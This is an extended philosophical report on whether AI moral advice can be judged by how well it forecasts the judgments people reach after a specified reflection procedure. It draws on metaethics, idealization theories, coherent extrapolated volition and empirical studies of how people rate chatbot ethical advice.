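# Predicting What People Would Endorse on Reflection as a Test of AI Moral Advice

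## Moral advice when there may be no moral facts

Artificial moral advisors are AI systems that help people make ethical decisions. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) treat fully fledged advisors as a future technology, but anyone can already ask a general-purpose chatbot a moral question. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of how researchers test the moral competence of language models, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar count such advisors as already in use.

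Suppose a woman promised her father that she would never sell the family house. He has died, her son needs money for medical treatment, and she asks a chatbot whether she may break the promise. The chatbot says she may and gives reasons. She would like to know whether it gives good moral advice.

How much she needs to know about the chatbot depends on how she uses its answer. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) distinguish learning by deference from learning by inspiration. If she defers to the chatbot, her belief is only as reliable as the chatbot is. Its reliability hardly matters if it inspires her by mentioning something she had overlooked, which she then thinks through herself.

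She could check a weather forecaster's accuracy by comparing a few hundred forecasts, such as a 70% chance of rain, with the weather that followed, but advice about the promise has no comparable outcome to check it against. If she sells the house, she will learn what it sold for, and perhaps that her sister no longer speaks to her, but neither outcome settles whether she wronged her father.

With no outcome to check moral advice against, researchers who test language models on ethics have mostly supplied their own standard. Of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared the model's verdicts with a reference standard, such as the votes of online crowd workers or the opinions of experts. Only ten tested whether a verdict fell within the range that reasonable people could accept. Snoswell and colleagues doubt that a moral question has a single correct answer when people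 reasonably disagree about it. Even when the crowd agrees, matching its verdict doesn't show that the model is right, because the crowd may be wrong.

### Realism and anti-realism

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether there is anything for the crowd to be right about. A stance-independent moral fact is one that holds whatever anyone thinks, feels or would think after reflection. Moral realism is the view that there are such facts, and moral anti-realism is the view that there are none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the contrast with a diamond. The diamond consists of carbon whatever anyone believes, and everybody could be wrong about it. But its value of $1,000 depends on us, because it would be worth more if we all thought it was.

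Realism would not solve the woman's problem by itself. If moral facts hold whatever we think, we could all be mistaken about them, so a realist still needs to give her some way of finding them out. But a realist can at least tell her that there is an answer for the advice to match. Anti-realists cannot tell her that, and they disagree about what they can offer instead. Their differences show in how they interpret the sentence "Breaking this promise is wrong."

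Error theorists interpret "Breaking this promise is wrong" as a claim that the act has the property of wrongness. They hold that nothing has this property, so the sentence is never true. "Breaking this promise is not wrong" is then true, but that does not make it morally permissible for the woman to break it, since on this view nothing is morally permissible either.

Expressivists deny that the sentence describes the act. On A. J. Ayer's early version, someone who says it is expressing disapproval, as if she had said "Breaking this promise!" in a tone of horror. Later philosophers such as Simon Blackburn have tried to justify calling such sentences true without claiming that wrongness is a property in the world.

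Relativists think the sentence can be true, but only relative to some person or group, so it may be true when the woman says it and false when her sister does. They are anti-realists only if they also think that people's attitudes set the standard. Someone who believed that different castes have different duties, regardless of what anyone thinks, would be both a relativist and a realist.

Constructivists hold that the sentence is true if the right procedure would yield it, for instance if rational contractors would agree on a rule against breaking promises of this kind. The procedure creates the moral fact rather than just detecting it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* lists Kantian, Humean, Aristotelian and Nietzschean versions. It adds that many readers find John Rawls's original version, which concerned only justice, compatible with realism.

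Philosophers disagree about whether a theory is realist if it makes moral truth depend on the attitudes people would have under better conditions. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act's moral status depends on how an omniscient, disinterested and dispassionate observer would respond to it. He called his theory objectivist because it doesn't require such an observer to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses it as a form of non-objectivism, and so as anti-realist. Peter Railton titled a paper "Moral Realism", though the encyclopedia cites it alongside views of this kind. Under Elizabeth Tropman's stricter 2018 test, a moral fact is objective only if it does not depend solely on the beliefs or attitudes of any actual or *hypothetical* agent. The definition of a stance-independent fact given above is similarly strict because it includes the words "or would think after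 reflection". Firth therefore counts as an anti-realist in this report, as does everyone else who thinks idealized attitudes determine what is right.

Anti-realism in this sense does not rule out moral knowledge, though error theory does. A person can know what a diamond is worth, and a constructivist can likewise say that the woman might know, or be wrong about, what the right procedure would yield.

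### Three things "moral expert" can mean

Suppose someone tells the woman that her chatbot is a moral expert. They could mean that it knows moral truths she doesn't, as a cardiologist knows about hearts. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is an expert of this kind. In the interview *Are there moral experts?*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath discusses the comparison with physics and cardiology, and what we would have to know about someone before we could reasonably defer to them. Most of us readily defer to experts on plate tectonics but feel uneasy deferring on right and wrong, and some philosophers count this unease as evidence against moral realism.

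The philosopher Michael Cholbi identifies two conditions behind the controversy and argues that both depend on moral theory. The epistemic condition is roughly that the expert knows, and the testimonial condition is roughly that others may take the expert's word for it. If he is right, the woman must settle a fair amount of ethics before she can certify the chatbot, although she hoped to use the chatbot to avoid that work.

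A more modest claim would be that the chatbot reasons well about moral questions, meaning that it notices what matters in a case, weighs it sensibly and does not contradict itself. We can judge much of this without knowing the right verdict. Snoswell and colleagues want evaluations to move in this direction, but so far they have done so only partly. In about half of the evaluations they surveyed, the model has to justify its verdict, and a third test whether it can weigh the morally relevant features of a case. Almost all of them use cases in which somebody has already picked out those features.

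*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compares the rubrics that people and frontier models write for analysing moral cases. Each rubric lists the considerations that a good analysis should cover, and the models' rubrics captured 83–89% of the considerations in the human ones. This is good evidence that models identify most of the considerations that people do. It is weaker evidence that they reason well, because listing considerations doesn't involve weighing them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a further concern from Haas and colleagues, who drew up a road map for such evaluations. They worry that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one of its own. If so, the woman could infer little about a model's next answer from good reasoning in the current one.

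Calling the chatbot an "expert" can also mean that it is good at predicting the moral judgments people reach after consideration. MedEthEx, a 2006 prototype advisor for doctors, was an early step towards this. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes how it worked. A medical ethicist went through a set of training cases, such as a patient who refuses treatment. For each possible response, she scored the intensity of four duties (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) and said which response was right overall. The program then worked out a rule that reproduced all her verdicts and applied it to new cases to predict what she would advise.

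Anyone could check MedEthEx's answers by asking the ethicist who trained it, without relying on a moral theory. But each training case needed one definitive answer, so the program could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and ethicists disagree about both principles and cases. It also predicted its trainer's judgment rather than that of the doctors and patients who would have to live with the advice.

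Someone can be skilled in one of these senses without being skilled in the others. For example, a pollster may forecast an abortion referendum to within a percentage point and still have nothing worthwhile to say about abortion.

### Why high ratings do not show expertise

*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) notes that people increasingly turn to ChatGPT and Claude for advice about their well-being. Many questions about well-being, such as whether to move a parent into care or leave a marriage, are also moral questions. One way to test the advice is to ask people what they think of it.

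People rate AI's moral evaluations favorably when researchers ask them to judge them. In an early experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults compared moral evaluations by GPT-4 with ones written by people, without being told which was which. They rated GPT-4's as more virtuous and more trustworthy. The human writers were undergraduates, so the standard of comparison was not high.

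In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared moral advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They judged the model's advice slightly more moral and trustworthy than Appiah's, and also more thoughtful and correct. Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

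Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used the same column and added judges with more experience of ethics. Their pilot had 187 participants: lay people, MBA students, and a small panel of academics and clergy. Asked to choose between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's without knowing the source, participants chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Lay people accounted for most of this preference. The panel chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but it had so few members that this result could easily be chance.

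These studies are fairly large and roughly agree, so there is little reason to doubt that people like the advice. But there are several reasons not to infer from this that the chatbot is an expert in any of the three senses.

One is style, since fluent prose is pleasant to read whether or not the advice in it is sound. Meincke and colleagues concede that their participants rated the substance of the advice and the quality of the writing together, even though they had given GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's prose to imitate. A published reply to Aharoni's experiment is titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*.

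People also prefer the AI's advice less often when they know its source. In their main experiment, with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues showed two groups the same two pieces of advice but named the sources for only one group. That group preferred the AI's advice in 46.8% of cases, compared with 53.7% for the group that didn't know the sources. A third group saw no advice and said only whom they would rather ask; they picked the AI in 27.4% of cases. The difference between the third group and the group that knew the sources is hard to interpret because their questions were worded differently, but the comparison between named and hidden sources does not have this problem.

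Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found something similar with older models. Their participants agreed less with justifications they believed a machine had written, regardless of who had written them. Some may have guessed "machine" because they disagreed, so this evidence is weaker. Myers and Everett found that people who agreed with an AI advisor's decision still expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human advisor.

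The ratings also record quick reactions. Participants read a stranger's letter and one or two replies, then gave an opinion. Meincke and colleagues threw out responses that took less than 20 seconds, which gives some idea of the pace. Participants got no further facts, no time to argue with other people, and no chance to change their minds a week later. For a realist, the popularity of a reply doesn't prove that it is right. An anti-realist may think that people's attitudes are all there is to go on, but then it matters a great deal which attitudes, and a quick reaction to a stranger's letter has no special authority.

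### The forecasting target

The forecasting target is the proposal to assess moral advice by how accurately it predicts reflectively endorsed judgments, which are the judgments people hold and stand by after informed reflection. It needs a reflection procedure, a stated, repeatable process of informing people and having them think or discuss before they judge. The AI system forecasts what people will judge at the end of the procedure, some people go through it, and someone compares the forecast with the result. In the woman's case, the system might forecast an 80% chance that she would stand by selling the house after learning her son's prognosis and the other ways of paying, and hearing the best case on each side. Her conclusion is an ordinary fact about her, so a realist, an expressivist and an error theorist can all agree on what it was, whatever they think of the promise.

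Evaluators could then check moral advice against what people would endorse on reflection, roughly as they check a weather forecast against the next day's rain. The comparison is only partial, and the proposal raises at least four questions. The first is which kind of reflection should count, since an evening alone with a reading list and a weekend of discussion with strangers may lead the same person to different conclusions. The second is whose reflection should count. It could be the woman's own, her family's, or that of a random sample of citizens, and people who have all reflected may still disagree, as MedEthEx's trainers would have. The third is how to score the prediction. A weather forecast doesn't affect the rain, but the woman may hear the system's prediction before she makes up her mind, and defer to it. The fourth is what the test would miss. If there are stance-independent moral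 facts, people could reflect as carefully as possible and still get them wrong, and a system that predicted their mistake would get a perfect score.

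## What it means to endorse a judgment on reflection

Idealization means replacing a person's actual attitudes with those they would have under better conditions, such as fuller information. We do this for each other in small ways. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice. You find only lemonade in the refrigerator, so you bring that, because you think your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice.

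Moral questions are harder, because it is less clear which conditions for judging them are better. Suppose Owen promised his mother ten years ago that he would never put her in a home. She now has dementia and wanders at night. Owen lives with her, sleeps about four hours and has started shouting at her. He asks a chatbot whether he should move her into care. Anyone checking the chatbot's advice against what Owen would endorse on reflection first has to say what that reflection consists of and how much of it he needs.

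### The main accounts

Philosophers have mostly used idealization to define what is good or right, which is more ambitious than using it to check advice. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, gives a formula that roughly fits many of these definitions: something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions.

The formula first appeared in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), where Michael Smith explained the appeal of such theories. When Owen judges that he ought to keep his promise, he seems to be stating a belief. The judgment also normally motivates him, and motivation requires desire. But a belief about how the world is doesn't by itself make anyone want anything. If Owen's belief is about what he would want under suitable conditions, its connection with his desires is easier to understand.

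The accounts differ over who does the valuing and what the ideal conditions are. Firth's ideal observer has six characteristics. It knows every nonmoral fact, and it can vividly imagine all of them at once, which Firth called omnipercipience. It is disinterested, so it favors nobody in particular, and dispassionate, so it feels no jealousy or self-love. Its reactions are consistent, and in every other respect it is a normal person. An act is right, roughly, if any such observer would approve of it. A summary hosted by the Swiss university EPFL explains that the observer's knowledge is limited to nonmoral facts because including moral facts would make the definition circular. In Owen's case, the observer has no mother to look after. It could still approve of children keeping promises to their parents, but it would not share his guilt.

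Richard Brandt's 1979 account concerns what the person himself would want, and it requires much less knowledge. According to *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988), the person draws on the science of his day, publicly accessible evidence and the principles of logic. He repeatedly and vividly brings to mind everything from these sources that could affect a particular desire. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and he considered a thing good if the person would desire it afterwards. If Owen's wish to keep his mother at home faded after he repeatedly pictured her falling on the stairs, Brandt would consider that wish irrational.

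For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. If Owen wants his mother gone at four in the morning but wishes he didn't, he doesn't value her absence. Lewis's ideal condition for valuing is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, so Owen would have to imagine both futures in as much detail as he could.

Owen's question is about what is right, but Brandt and Lewis were defining what is good or valuable. Smith comments in the 1989 symposium that a theory of rightness is best derived from a theory of value together with other things, so Brandt's and Lewis's definitions would only partly answer Owen's question.

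John Rawls started from judgments instead of desires. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he set aside the judgments we make hesitantly, when we are upset or frightened, or when we stand to gain from the answer, and called the rest our considered judgments. We then look for principles that account for these judgments, and when the two conflict, we revise one or the other until they fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. In wide reflective equilibrium, we also test our principles against rival theories and the arguments for them.

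Rawls's filter would exclude almost everything Owen thinks about his own mother, since he is upset and would get his evenings back if she moved. He could start instead from cases in which he has no stake. He may be sure that a woman who promised her husband he would die at home can still call an ambulance when he is choking, so such promises have limits. He then needs a principle that permits the ambulance call but forbids him to move his mother just because she bores him. Rawls did not say how to weigh the simplicity of a principle against the firmness of an intuition, so two people could start from the same judgments and reach different equilibria. Later researchers have modelled this possibility formally.

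### What an ideal self would do and what it would advise

Suppose an idealized Owen knew everything about dementia and had perfect self-control. He could look after his mother at home without ever raising his voice, and he would keep his promise. The actual Owen can't manage this, and if he copies his idealized self, his mother will suffer. The idealized Owen knows this, so if we asked him what the actual Owen should do, he might well say that Owen should move her.

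Peter Railton's 1986 account of a person's good uses the idealized self as an adviser. On this account, a person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances", free of cognitive error, and not choosing bad means to his ends. The idealized self forms these wants for the actual person's life.

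Smith took the same approach to reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that it is desirable for us to do what our fully rational selves would want us to do in our situation. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires as coherent and unified as possible. Smith later called this the advice model and contrasted it with the example model, on which we should do whatever our rational selves would do in their own situation.

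Smith also expected all fully rational people to agree on what to want in a given situation. If they wouldn't agree, there are no reasons of the kind he thought moral talk assumes. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) treats such disagreement as a recurring problem for dispositional theories, because if a value is whatever draws a certain response from us, it is unclear what to say when people respond differently.

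The advice model can also go wrong when the adviser knows far more than the person advised. David Sobel pointed out in 1994 that a vastly better informed self might see the ordinary self's life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the ordinary self would be better off dead.

The distinction determines how anyone testing a chatbot should word the question. A calm, well-rested person who is asked "Would you keep her at home?" is likely to describe what they would do themselves. A tester who wants advice about Owen's situation should ask "Should Owen, as he is now, move her into care?", which strangers who reflect on his behalf can answer as well as he can.

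### Too much information

Don Loeb (1995) traced full-information theories of a person's good to the intuitions that her good must have something to do with what motivates her and that her fully informed motivations are improvements on her uninformed ones. A realist can easily explain the second intuition, because information brings the person closer to the truth about value. An anti-realist needs a different explanation, and David Enoch has asked why anti-realists should idealize people's motivations at all. Critics have also attacked the second intuition by asking what it would be like to have all the information.

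Velleman objected to Brandt's instruction to represent the facts vividly, because there is more than one way to represent a fact vividly. Owen could learn about life in a care home from a table of falls per resident, a photograph of the day room, or a film of a woman asking for her coat so that she can go home. All three may be accurate, but they will affect him differently, and Brandt's instruction doesn't specify which one he should use.

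Sobel argued that knowing the facts about different lives is not enough to choose between them, because people also need some experience of living them. But experiencing one life changes how the next one feels. If Owen spends a year caring for his mother at home and then a year visiting her in care, he starts the second year exhausted from the first. Sobel considered giving the person amnesia after each life and then restoring all the memories together. It is doubtful whether anyone could absorb all those memories, or weigh them from a single point of view when some of the lives were lived without knowledge of the others.

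Connie Rosati (1995) challenged accounts on which a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the ways her life might go, as Norlin (1995) describes them in a review of her article. Rosati thought that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that becoming fully informed could turn her into someone whose wishes have no authority for her as she is now. Joe Carlsmith illustrated this worry in a 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values. He imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines and can't explain why in terms he would understand. Carlsmith would rather have puppies playing in the grass. The thought experiment assumes that he would agree with the galactic version if he became it, but this doesn't settle whether he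 should trust it now.

Each of these objections has a reply. Brandt limits the information to available evidence, which removes the need for a godlike mind but leaves Velleman's problem in place. On the advice model, Owen doesn't have to become his adviser or want to be like him. Rosati also objected that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations and so can't handle the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals for herself are already part of her motivations. Some change is also the purpose of reflection, because Owen would have little reason to learn more if nothing he learned could alter what he cares about.

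These replies work best when the information is limited. An evening with a geriatric nurse may change Owen's mind, but few people would say it makes him a different person. A short procedure is also easier to defend against Sobel, since it doesn't require Owen to have lived both lives. But someone still has to choose whether the film comes before or after the photograph.

### Conditions that guarantee the right answer

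Defining ideal conditions as whatever conditions lead people to judge correctly would not resolve these difficulties, as Crispin Wright showed. Under that definition, moving Owen's mother is right if and only if Owen would judge it right under whatever conditions it takes for him to get the answer right. This is true, but a parallel claim about the number of bricks in her house would be equally true, so we learn nothing about rightness from it. We would also have to know the right answer before we could check whether the conditions held.

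Wright therefore required a substantial specification, which describes the conditions without defining them as whatever leads to the right judgment. Firth's conditions mostly meet this requirement, since someone could in principle establish that an observer knew all the nonmoral facts and had no favorites. Words such as "unbiased" and "relevant" are harder to specify this way. If "unbiased" means "not swayed by considerations that don't matter morally", the condition again assumes the answer. A tester can replace the word with something observable, such as Owen having no financial interest in the outcome or answering before he learns what his sister thinks.

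Wright's requirement that a specification be substantial excludes empty accounts, but we still have to choose among the rest. For example, "after three whiskies" is a substantial specification but a bad one.

### When reflection alters what it is about

Another difficulty is that reflection can change the situation of the person who reflects. Suppose Owen wonders whether he should learn more about dementia before he decides. He plainly should, but if he were fully informed, he would have no use for more information and no desire to look for it. So an account on which he should do whatever he would want to do if fully informed gives the wrong answer. Robert Shope named this mistake the conditional fallacy in 1978. The fallacy is to analyse a claim using an "if" clause that, if it came true, would change whether the claim holds.

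The advice model handles this example, because a fully informed Owen could still want the ignorant Owen to read up. It doesn't handle cases where the adviser's existence would change the situation. If the question were whether anybody understands what Owen's mother is going through, for example, the answer would change because a fully informed Owen would understand.

Wright's own repair was to change the form of the claim. The ordinary version has the form:

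*Moving her is right if and only if: if conditions C held, Owen would judge it right.*

Wright moved the conditions to the front:

*If conditions C hold, then: moving her is right if and only if Owen judges it right.*

The second version applies only when C holds, so it avoids any distortion from introducing C into situations where it doesn't. But this excludes most of real life, where people are tired and poorly informed.

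The same problem arises in an actual test, because the facts can change while the person reflects. If Owen reflects for six weeks, his mother's illness progresses, and a visit to a care home may frighten her or secure her a place. By the end he may be answering a different question. The tester can prevent some of this by fixing the facts at a date, for example by asking whether Owen should have moved her given how things stood on March 1. Owen would then have to ignore what happened afterwards, which people aren't very good at.

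### Choosing between idealizations

The conditions for reflection can be properly specified in many different ways. Carlsmith asks what could make one set of conditions authoritative for a person, assuming that there are no independent facts about value for the outcome to match. He first looks for a procedure whose authority doesn't depend on the person's own attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, since someone who has it has nothing left to learn about the world. But if facts alone can't settle what Owen should want, knowing all of them won't settle how he should weigh his promise against his mother's safety. Adding empathy or calm to the conditions brings in a value judgment, because the facts don't explain why a person's calm judgments should count for more than their heated ones.

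Owen's present views about how to think may not be a good basis for choosing how to reflect. He may be as torn about them as he is about his mother, and they may be poor views. Some people would happily choose a procedure that kept them from correcting their mistakes.

He could also ask which procedure he would choose after idealization, but this only raises the question of how to idealize him for that choice. Approval from people who have been through a procedure is also weak evidence for it because, as Carlsmith points out, someone who can brainwash you can probably also make you describe the brainwashing as seeing the light.

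In one of his examples, an altruist learns that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods. She can confidently predict what she would think after reading it, but she still doesn't know whether her reflection should include reading it.

Carlsmith considers two replies in defense of idealization. The first is that the procedures might converge once people have thought for long enough. The second is that even if they don't converge, they may still agree about a good deal. For example, none of the people he could plausibly become wants to spend a lifetime eating bricks. He doubts that this is enough to make idealized values an authority that a person has to obey. He prefers to treat his hypothetical selves as advisers, and thinks it is up to him which of them to listen to.

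*The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* comes to a similar view by considering what would happen if one person could go through reflection several times. If small changes in the setup led her to adopt very different values with full confidence, her values would be under-defined, meaning there would be no uniquely correct account of them. The essay suggests experiments with simulated copies of a person, such as having one read Peter Singer before a certain blog and another read the blog first. It argues that people partly discover and partly create their values, and that they may reasonably protect some convictions from open-ended reflection. For example, Owen might refuse to reconsider his love for his mother, and it's hard to see what mistake he would be making.

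### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition idealizes humanity as a whole, unlike the accounts so far, which idealize one person at a time or an observer who stands in for all of us. He proposed it as a goal for an extremely advanced AI that its builders could reliably align with complicated goals. According to Arbital, the AI would do roughly what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could, could consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control.

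The word "coherent" means that the system would act only to the extent that most people, extrapolated in this way, would predictably want the same things. For example, it would prevent people from being used as raw material for paperclips if nearly everyone wanted that, but it would not decide pizza toppings if people never agreed on them. If people's extrapolated wishes had nothing in common, the method of extrapolation would be suspect, according to Arbital.

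The proposal needs a rule for combining people's wishes as well as one for idealizing them, and a bad combining rule could produce a terrible outcome even if everyone's wishes were idealized perfectly. A few people with strong wishes could outweigh many who hardly care, so the rule isn't necessarily a majority vote. One candidate was a bargaining procedure in which each party has an equal chance of becoming dictator if they fail to agree. In a note added to the article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection by Thomas Cederborg. If 1% of people truly wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell were a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, they could demand everything in return for not creating it.

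Coherent extrapolated volition shares two features with the forecasting target. Its advocates insist that builders must give a machine a question it can compute, rather than tell it to compute what is "right". They also hope that people who disagree about the answer can agree on the question, much as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to settle it by experiment. Owen and his sister may disagree about their mother and still agree on how to think it over, which is easier before either of them knows the result. But nobody could check the machine's answer against humanity's extrapolated wishes, because humanity will never know everything that the machine knows.

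### A judgment that someone can record

To make endorsement on reflection checkable, let *J(i, q, R)* be the judgment that person *i* gives on question *q* after reflection procedure *R*. In the example, *i* is Owen, *q* is "Given how things stood on March 1, should Owen move his mother into care?", and *R* is a description of what he does before he answers.

The description must not contain moral terms, for Wright's reason. "Owen hears a fair account of both options" won't do, because people who disagree about the options will disagree about what is fair. This would do:

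- Owen reads a 20-page briefing that a dementia charity and an association of home carers have both approved.
- He visits two care homes and spends a day with a family who look after a parent at home.
- He talks for an hour with someone who broke a promise like his and for an hour with someone who kept one.
- He answers yes or no on the second Sunday evening.

Deciding that these steps are worth taking is a value judgment. But a second team that didn't share that judgment could still carry out the steps and agree on whether Owen had completed them.

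Even a detailed *R* doesn't determine exactly how a person will reflect. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* divides a reflection procedure into an environment, meaning the options a person has, and a strategy, meaning how she uses them. The organizers control most of the environment, but Owen decides what to ask the manager of the care home. His answer may also depend on whom he talks to first. Philosophers call reflection path dependent when its outcome depends on the order or manner in which a person encounters the reasons. *J(i, q, R)* can therefore vary between runs of the same procedure, so a forecaster should give a probability, such as Pr[*J(i, q, R)* = yes] = 0.7.

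The notation makes it possible to compare three things that "what Owen would endorse on reflection" might mean.

It could mean the ideal limit. Suppose each procedure in the series *R*₁, *R*₂, *R*₃ and so on gives Owen more information and more time than the last. The ideal limit is the judgment that *J(i, q, Rₙ)* settles on as *n* grows without end. This reading is the closest to what Firth, Railton and Smith had in mind. At the limit, Owen would know what his mother feels when she wakes in a strange room, and he would have considered every argument about whether a promise still binds when the person who received it has forgotten it. Nobody can observe this judgment, and it may not exist, because his answers might alternate forever or a different series of procedures might lead him to a different judgment. If *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃ all produced the same answer, that would be some evidence of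 what the limit is, but *R*₄ could still produce a different answer.

Endorsing a judgment on reflection could mean endorsing it at the end of a fixed procedure, such as the two weeks described above. This can be observed, since Owen completes the steps, says yes on Sunday, and someone writes it down. Brandt wanted his theory to stay close to reality, so he counted a desire as irrational only if repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that "actually" makes no difference, because "would" still refers to something that hasn't happened. That objection doesn't apply once Owen has finished, because his reflection has then happened.

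The tester then knows only what Owen answered after these steps, in this order, on one occasion. Owen can't undo his visits to the care homes, so nobody will learn what he would have said if he had met the other family first. Testers can only compare procedures by assigning similar people to them at random. One answer also doesn't show whether 70% was a good forecast, and using a fixed procedure doesn't guarantee that Owen will still give the same answer on Monday.

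Finally, a judgment endorsed on reflection could be one that further reflection no longer changes. Owen's answer is stable if *J(i, q, R + S) = J(i, q, R)* for every further stage of reflection *S* on some list, where *R + S* means going through *R* and then *S*. The list might include a month's wait, a conversation with his sister, and an hour with the best argument against his answer. If Owen changes his mind after hearing the argument, testers know his answer wasn't stable, but even if he gets through the whole list without changing it, something that wasn't on the list might still change it.

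A judgment can also be stable for the wrong reasons. Owen may stick to his answer because he has stopped listening, or because he has signed the contract with the home and can't bear to reconsider. The convert to egoism in Carlsmith's example may also be entirely stable. But not every change of mind is a failure. If Owen's sister offers to take their mother three nights a week, he may well withdraw his yes because his situation has changed, and his answer to the question about March 1 can stay the same.

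Testers can approximate a reflectively endorsed judgment reasonably well by following a fixed procedure with a few further stages. They would record Owen's answer on the second Sunday, give him the best case against it, and ask him the same question a month later. The chatbot would have to predict both answers before he began the procedure.

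## The argument for treating moral expertise as forecasting

Suppose the chatbot predicts an 80% chance that Owen, after his two weeks of reading and visits, will say he should move his mother into care. He says yes on the second Sunday and again a month later. Over many cases like his, the chatbot's forecasts turn out to be accurate. Anyone who concludes that it therefore gives good moral advice is relying on something like this argument:

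1. There are no stance-independent moral facts.
2. So moral advice can be right or wrong only relative to someone's attitudes.
3. The attitudes that count are those people hold after informed reflection.
4. What people hold after a stated reflection procedure is an empirical matter, which researchers can observe in a sample.

Conclusion: evaluators can check moral advice as a forecast of what people would judge after that procedure.

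If the conclusion means only that researchers can score forecasts of considered judgments, it follows from premise 4 alone, and a realist can accept it too. The argument is interesting because it is also supposed to show that the score measures how good the advice is as moral advice. This stronger conclusion requires premises 2 and 3, which anti-realists themselves dispute.

### What follows if there are no moral facts

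Premise 1 alone doesn't show that we should judge moral advice by how well it predicts what people would endorse on reflection. Someone who denies that there are moral facts could assess the advice to Owen by what he thinks now, by the customs of his town, or not at all. Similarly, presumably no joke is funny regardless of what anyone finds amusing, but we needn't judge comedians by how well they predict what audiences would laugh at after a seminar on comedy. We could go by tonight's laughter or by the opinion of other comedians, or we could decline to rank them.

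Error theorists have a good case for "not at all". On their view, "Morally, you should move her" is untrue whatever Owen would think after two weeks. Adding "relative to Owen's attitudes" doesn't make the original claim true, because that claim was never about his attitudes. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, thinks that someone who gave up on moral truth, moral knowledge and justified moral belief should stop making moral judgments altogether, which would leave no moral advice to assess.

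Not every error theorist goes that far. Richard Joyce, who represents error theory in Finlay's *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (2007), has suggested that we might keep moral talk as a useful fiction. An error theorist of this kind could accept forecasting as a replacement, on the grounds that no advice is right but we can still ask for advice that people would stand by after reflection. But this proposal doesn't follow from the absence of moral facts, and we are free to reject it.

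Relativists accept premise 2 most easily, though they have to say whose attitudes they mean. If the truth of "You should move her" depends on the speaker's standards, and the speaker is a chatbot, Owen's considered judgment may not affect whether the sentence is true.

### Predicting and recommending

Expressivists think that to call an act right is to endorse it, which a report of someone's attitudes does not do. In Allan Gibbard's version, Owen's conclusion that he ought to move his mother is more like a plan than a belief about himself. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) quotes Gibbard's remark that in reasoning our way to a decision we must think as if some properties included a "conclusive to-be-doneness". The sentence "You would come to approve of moving her" has no to-be-doneness, so Owen can fully believe it without having decided anything.

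Simon Blackburn has long argued that kicking a dog is wrong because of the pain it causes the dog, not because we disapprove of it, and that it would still be wrong if we all came to approve of it. He offers this as a moral judgment, made by someone who disapproves of kicking dogs, so he doesn't think it commits him to realism. He can accept premise 1, as he understands it, and reject premise 2.

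Predictions and recommendations differ in who may be mistaken when Owen disagrees with the chatbot. If the chatbot predicts that he will say yes to moving his mother and he says no, the chatbot is wrong, but if it recommends moving her and he says no, he may be the one who is wrong. A recruiter might correctly predict that after a year at the firm Owen will think it's fine to pad his expenses, and nobody would take this as advice to pad them. Predicting what Owen would think after informed reflection isn't advice either, though it shows him in a better light.

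An advocate of the forecasting target can answer that Owen supplies the missing commitment himself. A driver who wants to be home by six can use a traffic report to choose a road, even though the report doesn't recommend one. Similarly, if Owen wants to do whatever he would endorse after the two weeks, and the chatbot tells him he would endorse moving his mother, he can decide. Expressivists can accept this, because the endorsement comes from Owen and the chatbot contributes only a fact. Carlsmith thought it was up to him which of his hypothetical selves to listen to, and Owen has chosen the one he would be after the two weeks.

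This works for people who have the commitment, but some don't. Owen's sister may believe that a promise to a parent binds absolutely. If so, she has no use for a forecast of what she would think after visiting two care homes, though a forecast that she would change her mind might give her a reason not to visit.

Owen's commitment is probably conditional. He would cancel the visits if the chatbot told him they would very likely make him stop caring whether his mother was frightened, much as Carlsmith's altruist might refuse to read the novel that would make her an egoist. The forecast therefore can't be the only thing that determines what he should do.

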